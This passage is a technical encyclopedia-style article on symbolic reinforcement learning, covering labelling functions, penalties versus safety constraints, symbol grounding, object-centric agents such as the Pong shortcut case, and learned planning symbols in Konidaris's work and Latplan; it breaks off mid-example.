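# Symbolic reinforcement learning: learned state abstractions and safety specifications

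## Background: reinforcement learning, symbols and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Symbolic reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation in discrete symbols, which represent objects, relations between them, and facts that are either true or false. Most deep reinforcement learning uses raw images or long lists of numbers that a neural network computes and people can't read. The symbolic approach borrows from symbolic artificial intelligence, an older tradition of programs that use logic and search to reason over human-readable statements. It is relevant to safety because people state safety rules in symbols, such as "never enter the lava", and applying such a rule requires something in the machine that corresponds to "lava".

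### States, actions and values

The standard model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, not on how the agent got there. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

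G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy a recursive equation, in which s′ is the next state and E stands for the average over what may happen:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the next actions a′. An agent needs only these values to choose an action, since it picks the action with the highest value.

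The following grid is small enough to work out by hand. K is a key, A the agent, L lava, D a locked door, and the dots are floor.

```
K  A  L  .  D
.  .  L  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
```

The agent has five actions, the four moves and "pick up", which works on the key's square. The episode ends when the agent reaches the door with the key. Every action has a reward of −1, opening the door adds 20, and γ is 1. A state is the agent's square plus whether it has the key, which makes 15 × 2 = 30 states and a table of 150 Q-values. On the square left of the door, with the key in hand, "right" has a Q-value of 20 − 1 = 19. "Down" has a Q-value of 17, because the agent then needs two more moves to reach the door.

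Q-learning, the classic tabular method, starts with arbitrary entries. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This works for a table of 150 entries. But if the agent sees the grid through a camera, even a 40 × 24 pixel colour picture contains 2,880 numbers, and with real images the agent would almost never see the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. Each update changes the network's weights, so experience in one state alters the values of many others. This lets the agent handle pictures it has never seen, but it also means that an engineer can no longer look up a row and correct it.

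### One scene in four descriptions

The opening scene of the grid can reach the agent in very different forms.

| Description | The opening scene |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 2,880 colour values |
| Learned vector | (0.83, −1.20, 0.07, …), the output of a network |
| Propositions | has_key: false; on_lava: false; at_door: false |
| Predicates over objects | left_of(key, agent); left_of(agent, lava1); locked(door); not holding(agent, key) |

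A proposition is a statement that is true or false in a state. A predicate is a proposition with slots for objects, such as locked( ). With predicates, adding a second door requires only a new name to put in the slots, rather than a whole new set of propositions. Grid-world software often already stores something close to this. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes each tile in MiniGrid, a family of grid-world tasks, as a triple of object type, colour and state (open, closed or locked, for instance), with predicates giving the objects' positions.

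A labelling function determines which propositions are true. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) defines it as a map from each state to the set of propositions that hold in it. With the propositions has_key, on_lava and at_door, the opening state of the grid maps to the empty set, and a state in which the agent enters a lava square with the key maps to {has_key, on_lava}. *ARM-FM* (2025) writes the labelling functions for a MiniGrid task with a key and a door as a few lines of code. has_key returns true if the agent is carrying an object of type "key", and at_goal looks up the type of the tile under the agent. This code reads the simulator's own records, so it can be wrong only if it has a bug. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) calls the labelling function "perfect" in its formal definition. A robot with a camera has no such records, so it must compute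 on_lava from the image, normally with a trained network, which makes mistakes.

A labelling function is also a state abstraction, meaning a function that maps many detailed states to one abstract state. The detailed states that share an abstract state form a cell. The three propositions above divide the grid's 30 states into six cells. One cell contains the twelve ordinary floor squares (including the key's square) without the key, and another contains the same twelve with the key. The other four are small cells for the lava and the door. This grouping loses information, because moving right ends in lava from two of the twelve floor squares but not from the other ten, and the abstract state does not distinguish the two groups.

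### Planning with operators

Symbols allow an agent to work out a course of action before trying it. The usual format goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. It describes each action by an operator with preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are true afterwards. For the grid, two operators are enough:

- fetch(key). Preconditions: on_floor(key), hand_empty. Effects: holding(key), not on_floor(key), not hand_empty.
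- open(door). Preconditions: holding(key), locked(door). Effect: not locked(door).

The goal is "not locked(door)". Only open(door) has that effect, but its precondition, holding(key), is false at the start. The operator fetch(key) makes holding(key) true, and its preconditions already hold. The plan is therefore fetch(key), then open(door), and a planner finds it without any trials in the grid.

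Each operator covers several moves. An option is a skill that runs for several steps and has conditions for starting and stopping, and the agent still has to learn how to carry it out. Neither operator includes lava, so the plan is correct whether the agent walks around the lava or through it. To avoid lava, a planner needs a symbol for it.

### Three senses of "symbolic"

Writers on the subject use "symbolic" for at least three properties, and much confusion comes from switching between them without saying so. A representation is discrete if it takes one of a limited number of values, readable if a person can tell from it what is true, and compositional if it is built from parts that keep their meaning in new combinations. The expression holding(agent, key) has all three properties. A warning lamp marked "lava" is discrete and readable but not compositional, because it has no parts. If the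 grid's 30 states are numbered in random order, the label "state 17" is discrete but neither readable nor compositional.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape, and requires that the system as a whole be systematically interpretable. A thermostat does not meet this definition. An observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the thermostat does not contain that rule in parts that could be used in other rules. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan, 2016) also makes compositional structure one of the principles of its proposal, with first-order logic as the classical model.

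Many current agents learn discrete codes, but these may not work as symbols. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, using IRIS, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment and describes each image with codes from a fixed list of 512. They trained it on Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and computed heatmaps of which image regions mattered for each code. They then cut out those regions and used a pre-trained image network to measure how similar the cut-outs for each code were. For most codes, the cut-outs were barely more similar than ones chosen at random. A handful of codes matched something recognizable, such as grass, water or stone, though some of these had occasional exceptions. The method is rough, since nine in ten of the heatmaps were empty and the team discarded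 them, but visual inspection supported the same conclusion. The team plausibly suggests that this happens because training only requires the codes to reconstruct the whole image together, so nothing pushes the model to represent one object with one code.

Good scores do not show that an agent has found symbols. *Harnessing Discrete Representations For Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports an experiment that gave the same learned codes to two otherwise equivalent models, to one as the codebook's vectors and to the other as strings of zeros with a single one marking each code's index. Both versions are discrete and carry the same information, but the model given zeros and ones predicted far better, so the advantage seems to come from sparse binary input rather than discreteness.

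### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Suppose the lava damages the robot without stopping it, and the designer subtracts 3 points each time the agent enters a lava square. After two actions to fetch the key, the straight route to the door takes four moves, one of them into lava, for a return of 20 − 6 − 3 = 11. The detour through the bottom row takes eight moves, for a return of 20 − 10 = 10. The best policy is therefore to go through the lava, and better training will not help because a perfectly trained agent would do this every time.

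With a penalty of 5, the detour wins on this map, returning 10 against the lava route's 9. If the strip of lava were two rows longer, with the gap in a new fifth row, the detour would return 6 and the lava route would win again. The designer meant to prohibit stepping in lava, but the penalty only makes the agent weigh lava against extra steps. Some benchmarks have no explicit lava penalty. In MiniGrid's LavaGap task, according to *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024), falling into lava ends the game with a reward of 0, the same as running out of time.

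A constraint keeps the two quantities apart. In a constrained MDP, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, the agent maximises expected return among only those policies whose expected cost J_C stays within a threshold d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

If the cost is 1 on lava and 0 elsewhere, and d is 0, the straight route is inadmissible on every map, however long the detour. If the threshold is above zero, there may be no penalty that works. Suppose the designer tolerates lava in one run out of ten. The best admissible policy then takes the straight route with probability 0.1. A penalty below 4 makes the straight route best in every run, a penalty above 4 makes the detour best in every run, and at exactly 4 all mixtures of the two tie, so no penalty singles out the desired policy. Calvo-Fullana,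 Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise give a simple constrained problem whose optimal policy no linear combination of rewards can induce. The same problem occurs outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Any fixed penalty weight on sin x puts the solution at one end of the interval, where it either breaks the limit or leaves cos x much larger than necessary.

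Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take a lot of work. Roy and colleagues trained agents to reach a goal in a game arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in store 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each requirement. Many weights worked when the marker was the only requirement. When they added the lava requirement, only 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and still did the task well. None of the 343 combinations worked for all three requirements. A finer search might have found a few, but each attempt would have required a full training run. Their alternative adjusts the weights automatically, raising a weight while the agent violates the requirement and lowering it once the agent complies.

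Constraints also have limits. A 99% requirement applies on average, so the agent may still enter lava sometimes, and a method that reacts to violations during training requires some to occur. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit mere preferences, and they warn that a constraint satisfied on the training data may fail on new data. Stricter tools exist for rules that must always hold. A safety specification formally states what must never happen, or what may happen only with a bounded probability. Linear temporal logic can express a rule such as "always not on_lava", and a shield can block actions that might break it.

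### Symbol grounding

These devices all assume that on_lava is true exactly where there is lava. Connecting a symbol to the observations in which it should be true is called symbol grounding, a term from Harnad. Harnad asked how the meaning of a symbol could belong to the system itself instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He gave the example of a person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to other entries, so the person never learns what any of the words refer to. Defenders of purely symbolic models replied that one need only connect the symbols to the world in the right way, but Harnad considered making that connection nearly the whole problem.

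Harnad proposed a hybrid system. Detectors learned from sensory input, perhaps by neural networks, pick out the features that distinguish horses from everything else, and the word "horse" names what they detect. Words grounded this way can be combined. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could identify one from the description "horse with stripes", because the compound inherits its grounding from its parts. It also inherits their faults. If the detector behind on_lava misses dark, cooling lava, then the rule "always not on_lava", though logically sound, permits the agent to walk on it.

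*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reads Harnad's symbol grounding argument as aimed only at symbolic AI. In a footnote, Harnad restricts it further to the modelling of cognition, since a machine that does its job doesn't need intrinsic meaning. Safe reinforcement learning doesn't need intrinsic meaning either, but it does need a labelling function that is correct, including in states that nobody saw during training. Garnelo and colleagues thought that deep learning was already a workable answer to the grounding problem where people supply labelled examples, but that a full solution would have to work without them. However, an agent that invents its own symbols has no examples that tie any of them to a specific hazard such as lava.

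One question is what an agent gains from symbols that a deep network does not already give it. A separate question is whether anyone can trust a safety rule written in symbols the agent learned itself.

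## What a symbolic description of the state adds to deep reinforcement learning

Garnelo and colleagues saw four weaknesses in the deep agents of 2016. The agents needed huge amounts of data, failed on tasks that differed only slightly from their training, reacted to each input without planning or reasoning, and gave no readable reasons for their actions. The team proposed that a neural network translate images into symbols and that a symbolic program choose the actions, and argued that this design could address all four weaknesses. The evidence differs a great deal between the four. The team's own experiment tested learning speed and transfer, but it illustrated readability only with an example, and the system did hardly any reasoning.

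### From pixels to Q-tables

The test was a simple game in which the agent, a plus sign, moves up, down, left or right over a board of crosses and circles. The agent gains 1 point for touching a cross and loses 1 for touching a circle, and the touched object then disappears. In some versions the objects form a fixed grid, while in others the game scatters them at random each time.

The system first finds the objects using a convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images without human labels. The team trained a small one, with a single layer of feature detectors, on 5,000 randomly generated boards. For each pixel, the system finds the strongest detector response and keeps the pixel if that response exceeds a threshold. Ideally, each remaining pixel marks one object. The system then compares the responses of all the detectors at these pixels. Two objects count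 as the same type if the sum of squared differences between their responses is below a limit the team set by hand. An object that matches no existing type starts a new one.

Next, the system has to recognise each object from one frame to the next. It scores every possible match by

L = w₁ · 1/(1 + d) + w₂ · T + w₃ · 1/(1 + ΔN)

Here d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability that an object of the first type turns into one of the second, and ΔN is the difference in the number of neighbours. The team chose the weights w by hand. An extra type, "non-existent", covers objects that appear or vanish, so a cross changes to "non-existent" when the agent collects it.

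The system then replaces absolute positions with relative ones. For each pair of objects within a set distance of each other, it records their relative position and how this changes between frames. Each pair of object types has its own Q-table, which is learned by ordinary Q-learning. To choose an action, the agent adds up the values from all the tables that apply. If there is a cross directly to its right and a circle directly above it, the agent–cross table gives "right" a value near 1 and the agent–circle table gives "up" a value near −1, so the agent moves right. All crosses share a table, so what the agent learns from one cross applies to the others.

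### What the experiment found

The team trained 20 agents for up to 1,000 epochs of 100 steps each and tested them on ten games after every tenth epoch. They compared the results with those of DQN (deep Q-network), the best-known deep version of Q-learning. The main measure was the percentage of crosses among the objects an agent collected, which is about 50% for an agent that collects objects regardless of type.

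On the fixed grid, DQN reached 100% within a few hundred epochs because it learned that moving diagonally downward hits only crosses. The symbolic agent reached about 70%. On random layouts, the symbolic agent again reached about 70%, with an effective policy after about 200 epochs, while DQN stayed near 50% for all 1,000. The symbolic agent had the same advantage when both agents were trained on the grid and then tested on random layouts. The learning curves leave out the autoencoder's pre-training, but its 5,000 images equal only 50 epochs' worth of frames, too few to explain the difference.

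Much of the symbolic agent's advantage came from built-in assumptions, which Garnelo and colleagues call "common sense priors": objects persist, objects that look alike behave alike, only relative position matters, and distant objects can be ignored. These assumptions help on the random boards, where DQN has to learn from examples that a cross in one corner is worth as much as a cross in another. On the fixed grid, absolute position predicts everything, so ignoring it puts the agent at a disadvantage. Ignoring distant objects can also leave an agent stuck when it is surrounded by circles, because it doesn't see the crosses farther away. Garnelo and colleagues accept that the agent may never find the best policy.

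### The same symbols with different assumptions

A follow-up makes it easier to separate the effect of the symbols from the effect of the assumptions. d'Avila Garcez, Dutra and Alonso (2018), in *Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense*, gave their program the type and position of every object, so they tested decision-making and not perception. They rebuilt a simplified version of the 2016 agent and then changed two of its rules. In the rebuilt version, every reward updates all the tables, so a nearby circle gets credit for a reward that came from a cross. The first change gives credit only to the object the agent is touching. The second divides each Q-value by the squared distance to its object before adding the values up.

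Dividing by the squared distance can change which cross the agent takes first. Suppose one cross is directly to the agent's left and two more are three and four squares to its right. With a discount factor of 0.9, each cross, considered on its own, contributes 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ if the agent would reach it on its nth move. The plain sum is 1 + 0.66 + 0.59 = 2.25 for "left" and 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.35 for "right", so the agent moves away from the cross beside it. When each term is divided by the squared distance to its cross, the sums become 1.11 for "left" and 0.95 for "right", so the agent takes the near cross first.

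With both changes, an agent trained only on the fixed grid collected almost 100% crosses on random layouts without further training. The rebuilt agent without the changes managed 15%, which is worse than chance because in many runs it collected nothing. This is the most informative comparison in the study, since both agents had the same symbols. Either change alone helped, but only the two together gave the high scores. The comparison with DQN is weaker because the team took DQN's 50% for this test from the 2016 paper, and in their own runs, with little tuning, DQN did badly even on the fixed grid. d'Avila Garcez and colleagues also report total scores, because the percentage measure can overrate a cautious agent. An agent that collects a single cross and then stops scores 100%.

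The improved agent still failed one transfer test. It trained on a small board where it never moved up into a circle. On a new board with a circle above the agent, it collected the circle before the cross in every episode. Plain Q-learning, which wandered at random, did better. The improved agent's Q-tables store the value of an action at a relative position. They contain no general fact such as "circles are bad", even though "circle" is one of the agent's symbols.

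### Faster learning

Newer systems learn faster with objects or rules, usually because the symbols bring in knowledge from elsewhere. The agent in *AXIOM* (2025) groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types and models their motion with a few simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. With only 10,000 steps per game, it outperformed deep reinforcement learning agents on ten small games. The team designed these games itself, and their single-coloured shapes follow continuous paths and seldom interact, as the model assumes. The agent normally learns how close two objects must be to affect each other. Fixing this distance by hand raised the reward in most of the games, but someone had to tune it for each one.

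Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added logical rules to DQN. They took the rules from earlier work, where they had been learned on a 5 × 5 grid with one key and one door. One rule is to pick up a key if it has the same colour as the door and the agent is carrying nothing. On larger grids, the rules bias the agent's choices but don't dictate them. When the agent explores, it gives weight ρ to actions that the rules suggest and 1 − ρ to all others. When it exploits, it multiplies each Q-value by 1 + εw, where w is the action's weight and ε is the exploration rate. The rules lose influence as ε shrinks during training.

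On an 8 × 8 grid with one key, the rules made little difference. With two or four keys of different colours, the agent's average return was more than twice DQN's, and the reasoning added at most about 5% to the training time. Most runs used a ρ of 0.8. When ρ was close to 1, the agent did worse because it relied too heavily on rules from a simpler task. On a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, every method did poorly. The method also assumes that someone already knows the predicates and how to compute them from the state, so the reported gains don't account for the work of obtaining them. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise leaves the choice of predicates to the task designer.

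### Readable decisions

The best case for readability comes from Pong, in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built an agent whose decisions must pass through concepts that people understand. The agent starts from a list of objects and their properties, which hand-written functions turn into relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the team then converts the network into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as or better than deep agents that learn from images.

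The Pong tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on screen, which makes the paddle the more reliable signal. Nobody had noticed the shortcut in deep agents, because importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision, marked the ball and both paddles. When the team made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both the deep agent and the concept agent fell to the level of random play. The team then removed the opponent from the concept agent's list of objects and retrained it, and the new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or not.

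This diagnosis relied on concepts that the team could trust. The object positions came from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory, and people wrote the relations. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a less accurate detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in the game Kangaroo, but this test used the neural version of the agent, not the readable tree.

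Readability is harder to judge when the agent learns its concepts. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that follow rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder" and let them learn what "left of" means, which depends on the game. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs from platform to platform to rescue a young kangaroo, the ladder has to be on the player's own platform. In Skiing, "left of a flag" is more useful if it means to the left of the flag and a little before it. A small network takes the offset between two objects and gives a truth value between 0 and 1. If reward were the only training signal, the network could swap left and right. To prevent this, a large language model writes a generic definition of each relation as code, and training penalises the network for departing from it on a 49 × 49 grid of offsets. The penalty can fade as training goes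 on.

On a version of Kangaroo without enemies, agents with learned relations scored about 3,540 or 3,625, depending on the language model, against 3,683 with hand-written relations and 1,045 for a purely neural agent. The language models' definitions, used unchanged, gave 1,112 and 910. But in some runs, mostly those with too weak a penalty, some learned relations were wrong. "Left of ladder" responded to a ladder on a different platform, and "on ladder" favoured the top platform, where the reward is largest. Reading the rules would not reveal these errors, because the wording is the same whether a relation is right or wrong. Neither would checking the score, because Shindo and colleagues found the errors in agents with reasonable returns. In the full game, one of their agents had the highest return but rescued the young kangaroo only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for the agent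 with hand-written relations.

### Transfer to altered games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested the 2016 claim about transfer much more broadly in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built HackAtari, a collection of Atari games altered through their memory, mostly to make them easier. In one version of Freeway, for instance, a chicken has to cross a road on which all the cars have stopped. About 130 people practised on an original game for 10 to 15 minutes before trying an altered one, and their average scores rose in 13 of 15 games. Every type of agent did worse on the altered games overall. The concept agents with decision trees lost least, about 20%. As expected, changes of colour hardly affected agents that work with objects, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops.

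Even these gains may not come from the symbols. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise similar agents on ordinary Pong, using different descriptions of the game. Some agents received images with everything except the objects blacked out, and one received a list of numbers for the objects' positions and other properties. They then tested the agents against an opponent that stands still while the ball approaches the agent, or against an invisible one. Scores range from −21 at worst to 21 at best.

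| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greyscale image | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects on a black background | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| One image layer per object type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The list of properties is the most symbolic of these descriptions, and it transferred worst. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the image network's preference for nearby features helped, since the ball bounces off the agent's paddle. In a list, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's. Each agent had only three training runs, and some scores in the middle column vary widely, but the list-based agent's performance collapsed completely.

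Masking can hide a hazard from the agent without lowering its score on the original game. In River Raid the player flies a jet along a river and must not hit the banks, but the masks remove the river. Agents with masks still scored about 8,000 on the original game, because they could learn the river's course by playing. On a version with a straightened river, their scores fell to between 2,700 and 2,950, while the score of the agent with the full image fell only from about 7,850 to 6,690.

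### The scaling objection

A large enough network with enough data may learn the objects and relations it needs, and some evidence supports this. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the hand-written relations, the decision trees got worse on six of nine games but the neural versions on only one, because a network can compute distances itself. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles, 2025) re-examined four papers in which policies written as short programs had transferred better than neural ones. Neural policies did as well once they had a simpler architecture, the same sparse inputs as the programs, and rewards that allowed safer behaviour, such as driving slowly. Part of the advantage originally credited to the programs therefore came from their inputs. In the HackAtari tests, IMPALA, which uses a more complex network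 and collects experience on many machines at once, stayed above human level on average even on the altered games.

Defenders of built-in structure answer that more data of the same kind can't help an agent distinguish two things that always occur together. In ordinary Pong, an agent loses almost nothing by following the opponent's paddle, however many games it plays. IMPALA's average also obscures large losses. Its performance dropped by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people. Blüml and colleagues conclude that computing power, large networks and long training do not guarantee that an agent learns the intended task, and recommend building in more human-like assumptions.

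That answer is convincing about the amount of data but not about its variety. Deep agents play the altered versions of Pong well if they train on them. The HackAtari agents each learned a single game from scratch, and all the deep ones except IMPALA used a network design from 2015, so the results provide little evidence about large models that train on many different tasks. Symbols alone don't remove the problem either. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) notes that reasoning over objects does not break the correlation between ball and paddle, and the list-based Pong agent confirms this. In Pong, the symbols did allow people to find the shortcut and remove it. Rajabpour and colleagues think programs may still transfer better on tasks that require structures such as a stack, and they ask for benchmarks that test this.

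### High-level reasoning

The claim about high-level reasoning has the least evidence. The 2016 agent looks up values and adds them, so it is as reactive as DQN. Garnelo and colleagues left planning and reasoning by analogy to future work. The later rule-based agents only deduce what to do now. In Veronese and colleagues' system, a logic solver checks which rules fit the current state and returns the suggested actions. The agent in *AXIOM* goes further by predicting how objects will move and what reward will follow. But none of these systems learns the operators that a planner such as STRIPS needs.

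## How symbols for planning are learned

In the key-and-door grid, a person wrote the planner's propositions and operators. An agent that must learn them itself can derive symbols from its existing skills, compress images into strings of bits, or select from candidate predicates that people, demonstrations or pre-trained models provide. The choice matters for safety because each method uses its own criterion to decide which facts get a symbol, and these criteria seldom include whether something is dangerous.

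### Symbols from skills

*Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2014) identifies the symbols an agent needs to judge whether a plan is feasible. The agent already has a set of options, each with an initiation set of states where it can start. A plan is a sequence of options, and it is feasible if the agent is certain to be able to execute every option in it. The paper treats a symbol as the name of a test that the agent can run on any state, and therefore also as the name of the set of states that pass.

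Two options are enough to show the argument on the grid. Let "fetch" start on any of the twelve ordinary floor squares without the key, and end on the key's square with the key. Let "open" start on any of the same squares with the key, and end at the door. The image Im(Z, o) is the set of states where the agent might be after executing option o from somewhere in the set Z. If I(o) is the initiation set of o, the plan "fetch, then open" is feasible from Z exactly when

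Z ⊆ I(fetch) and Im(Z, fetch) ⊆ I(open)

Here Z contains only the starting state, which is in I(fetch). The image contains only the state where the agent is on the key's square holding the key, which is in I(open), so the plan is feasible. The reverse order fails at the first step because the agent has no key. If "fetch" sometimes dropped the key on the way, the image would include a state without the key and the plan would fail the test, even if it usually worked.

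Longer plans need one such check per option. An agent that can represent every initiation set and compute every image can therefore tell whether any plan is feasible, so these symbols are sufficient. They are also necessary, because the checks succeed if and only if the plan is feasible, so any other correct test must express the same conditions. Konidaris and colleagues argue that one can always construct an environment where a different test gives a wrong answer, though it may work in some environments, such as one where every option sets a few bits showing which options can run next.

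An option's image has no compact description if the option sends every starting state to its own arbitrary end state. Many robot skills are simpler because they finish in much the same place wherever they start. For these, the agent needs only one set of end states per option. It can then draw a graph with an arrow from one option to another whenever all the end states of the first are in the initiation set of the second, and plan by finding a path through the graph. An option such as "walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms, so the agent splits it into one option per door. Other skills change only some of the variables. Grasping a cup, for instance, doesn't move the robot to another room, so the image combines new values for the hand with old values for everything else.

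The team first tried this in a simulated playroom with 33 sensor values and 20 options. They described the options by hand, and a program converted the descriptions into 20 symbols. Using these symbols, a standard planner found a 13-step plan in about 3 milliseconds. The team also trained decision trees to learn the tests from 5,000 examples, but the learned tests were only approximate. For example, the agent needs the light to be on to press the green button, and any light level above 0 counts as on, but the learned test required a level above 0.44.

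*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) allows for such uncertainty by replacing sets of states with probability distributions. The paper's agent learned to plan in the Treasure Game, where a player must work handles that open and close doors, fetch a key, unlock a door, take the treasure and return to the start. The state consists of nine numbers, such as the positions of the player and the key, and the agent had nine hand-coded options, such as "go left" and "climb the ladder". It executed 4,000 randomly chosen options and grouped the results by which variables changed and how. This produced 30 symbols and 345 rules. A planner then took less than 0.2 seconds to solve the full game, which requires at least 42 options, or roughly 3,800 low-level actions.

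Many of the 345 rules describe impossible situations. From its experience with the top ladder, the agent learned that it could climb down whenever it was high enough, including at positions inside solid concrete. This error did no harm because the agent could never reach those positions. But it shows that the data do not constrain a learned test in places the agent has never visited, including any hazards it has avoided so far.

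The same method worked on a real robot that moved a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. The robot had ten motor skills and learned its symbols from 167 executions that the team chose by hand. One symbol covered positions in front of the cupboard and another covered scenes with the cupboard door open, both of which affect whether the robot can pick up the bottle. The robot also wrongly learned that driving from the cooler to the cupboard had a 4% chance of flipping the light switch, because of an image-compression error in a single recorded transition.

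### Hazards that need no symbol

The cupboard door gets a symbol because a closed door prevents the robot from using a skill, but lava that damages the robot without stopping it would not get one. On the grid, "open" has the same initiation set and the same end state whichever route it takes. The theory's necessary and sufficient symbols are therefore identical for the safe and unsafe versions of the skill, and the same plans are feasible with either.

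The 2018 version also predicts how much reward each option earns, but this doesn't solve the problem. Even with a penalty for entering lava, the model would contain a single reward number for "open", and a reader could not tell whether lava or a longer walk had lowered it.

The agent learns a symbol for a hazard if the hazard changes what the agent can do next. If the lava trapped the robot, "open" could end in the lava with no other option available, and the agent would need a symbol to separate lava from floor. A designer could get the same effect by adding a skill that can start only if the robot is undamaged, but the designer would have to know about the hazard and give the robot a way to detect damage.

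The symbols a robot needs for planning change when its skills change, even if the room stays the same. Konidaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that can drive to the middle of each wall. Its symbols would be something like "at the left wall". If the robot instead follows walls until they end, it needs symbols for the corners. A safety rule written with the first set of symbols might not be expressible in the second.

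### Symbols from images

Latplan learns without being given skills or labels. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced the system, which solved picture versions of three puzzles. Latplan trains on pairs of images that show a scene before and after one unlabeled action. After training, it takes a picture of the current situation and a picture of the goal, and produces a series of pictures leading from one to the other.

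An autoencoder converts each image into a fixed number of bits and rebuilds the image from them. Ordinary networks produce values between 0 and 1, so during training Latplan adds random noise to each value and gradually pushes the results towards 0 or 1. Rounding the values only after training does not work, because the decoder was not trained on rounded values. By the end of Latplan's training, the decoder can rebuild images from bits alone, and the planner can use each bit as a proposition.

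The simplest version turns every observed change directly into an operator. Suppose the code before an action is 0011 and the code afterwards is 0101. With the bits named z0 to z3, the operator is:

- Preconditions: not z0, not z1, z2, z3.
- Effects: z1, not z2.

This only reproduces changes Latplan has already seen. The full version, described by Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) in a longer paper also titled *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, groups the changes into at most 6,000 actions. For each action, it learns which bits become true and which become false. STRIPS requires these effects to be the same wherever the action applies, so the team built this restriction into the network and trained that network together with the autoencoder. This joint training adjusts the codes until simple operators can describe the changes. A second network infers the state before an action from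 the state after it, which gives the preconditions.

The team tested Latplan on seven sets of 40 problems, which included sliding-tile puzzles, stacks of blocks and the box-pushing game Sokoban. With the best search method they tried, it found plans for 270 of the 280 problems, and 256 of these plans were valid. The other 14 were correct according to the learned operators, but a checking program found that the pictures did not show a legal solution. The totals are somewhat inflated because the team chose the best network settings for each set by counting valid plans. An earlier version with less accurate preconditions found only 213 plans, all valid. It solved one of the 40 block-stacking problems, compared with 33 for the full version.

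Latplan's bits have no names, and a person can look at the decoded pictures but cannot tell what a given bit means, so there is no obvious way to write a rule such as "never enter the lava" in terms of the bits. The goal must also be one complete state, not a condition such as "the door is open". Adding an object means retraining the whole system. The training images must be sampled evenly from all possible states, which is easy with a puzzle generator, but with a real robot it would mean photographing the robot in dangerous states too.

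### One state with several codes

Asai and Kajino (2019), in *Towards Stable Symbol Grounding with Zero-Suppressed State AutoEncoder*, found that Latplan could give the same real situation several different codes, which they call the symbol stability problem. It arises because the autoencoder usually has more bits than it needs. The decoder learns to ignore the spare bits, so random sampling inside the network or slight noise in the camera image can flip them without making the rebuilt picture any worse.

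A planner has no way of knowing that a bit is irrelevant. Suppose that two bits record whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open, and that a third bit is spare. Training included one picture pair for fetching the key and one for opening the door, but the spare bit flipped between them:

```
000  ──fetch──>  100          101  ──open──>  111
no key           key          key             key, door open
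```

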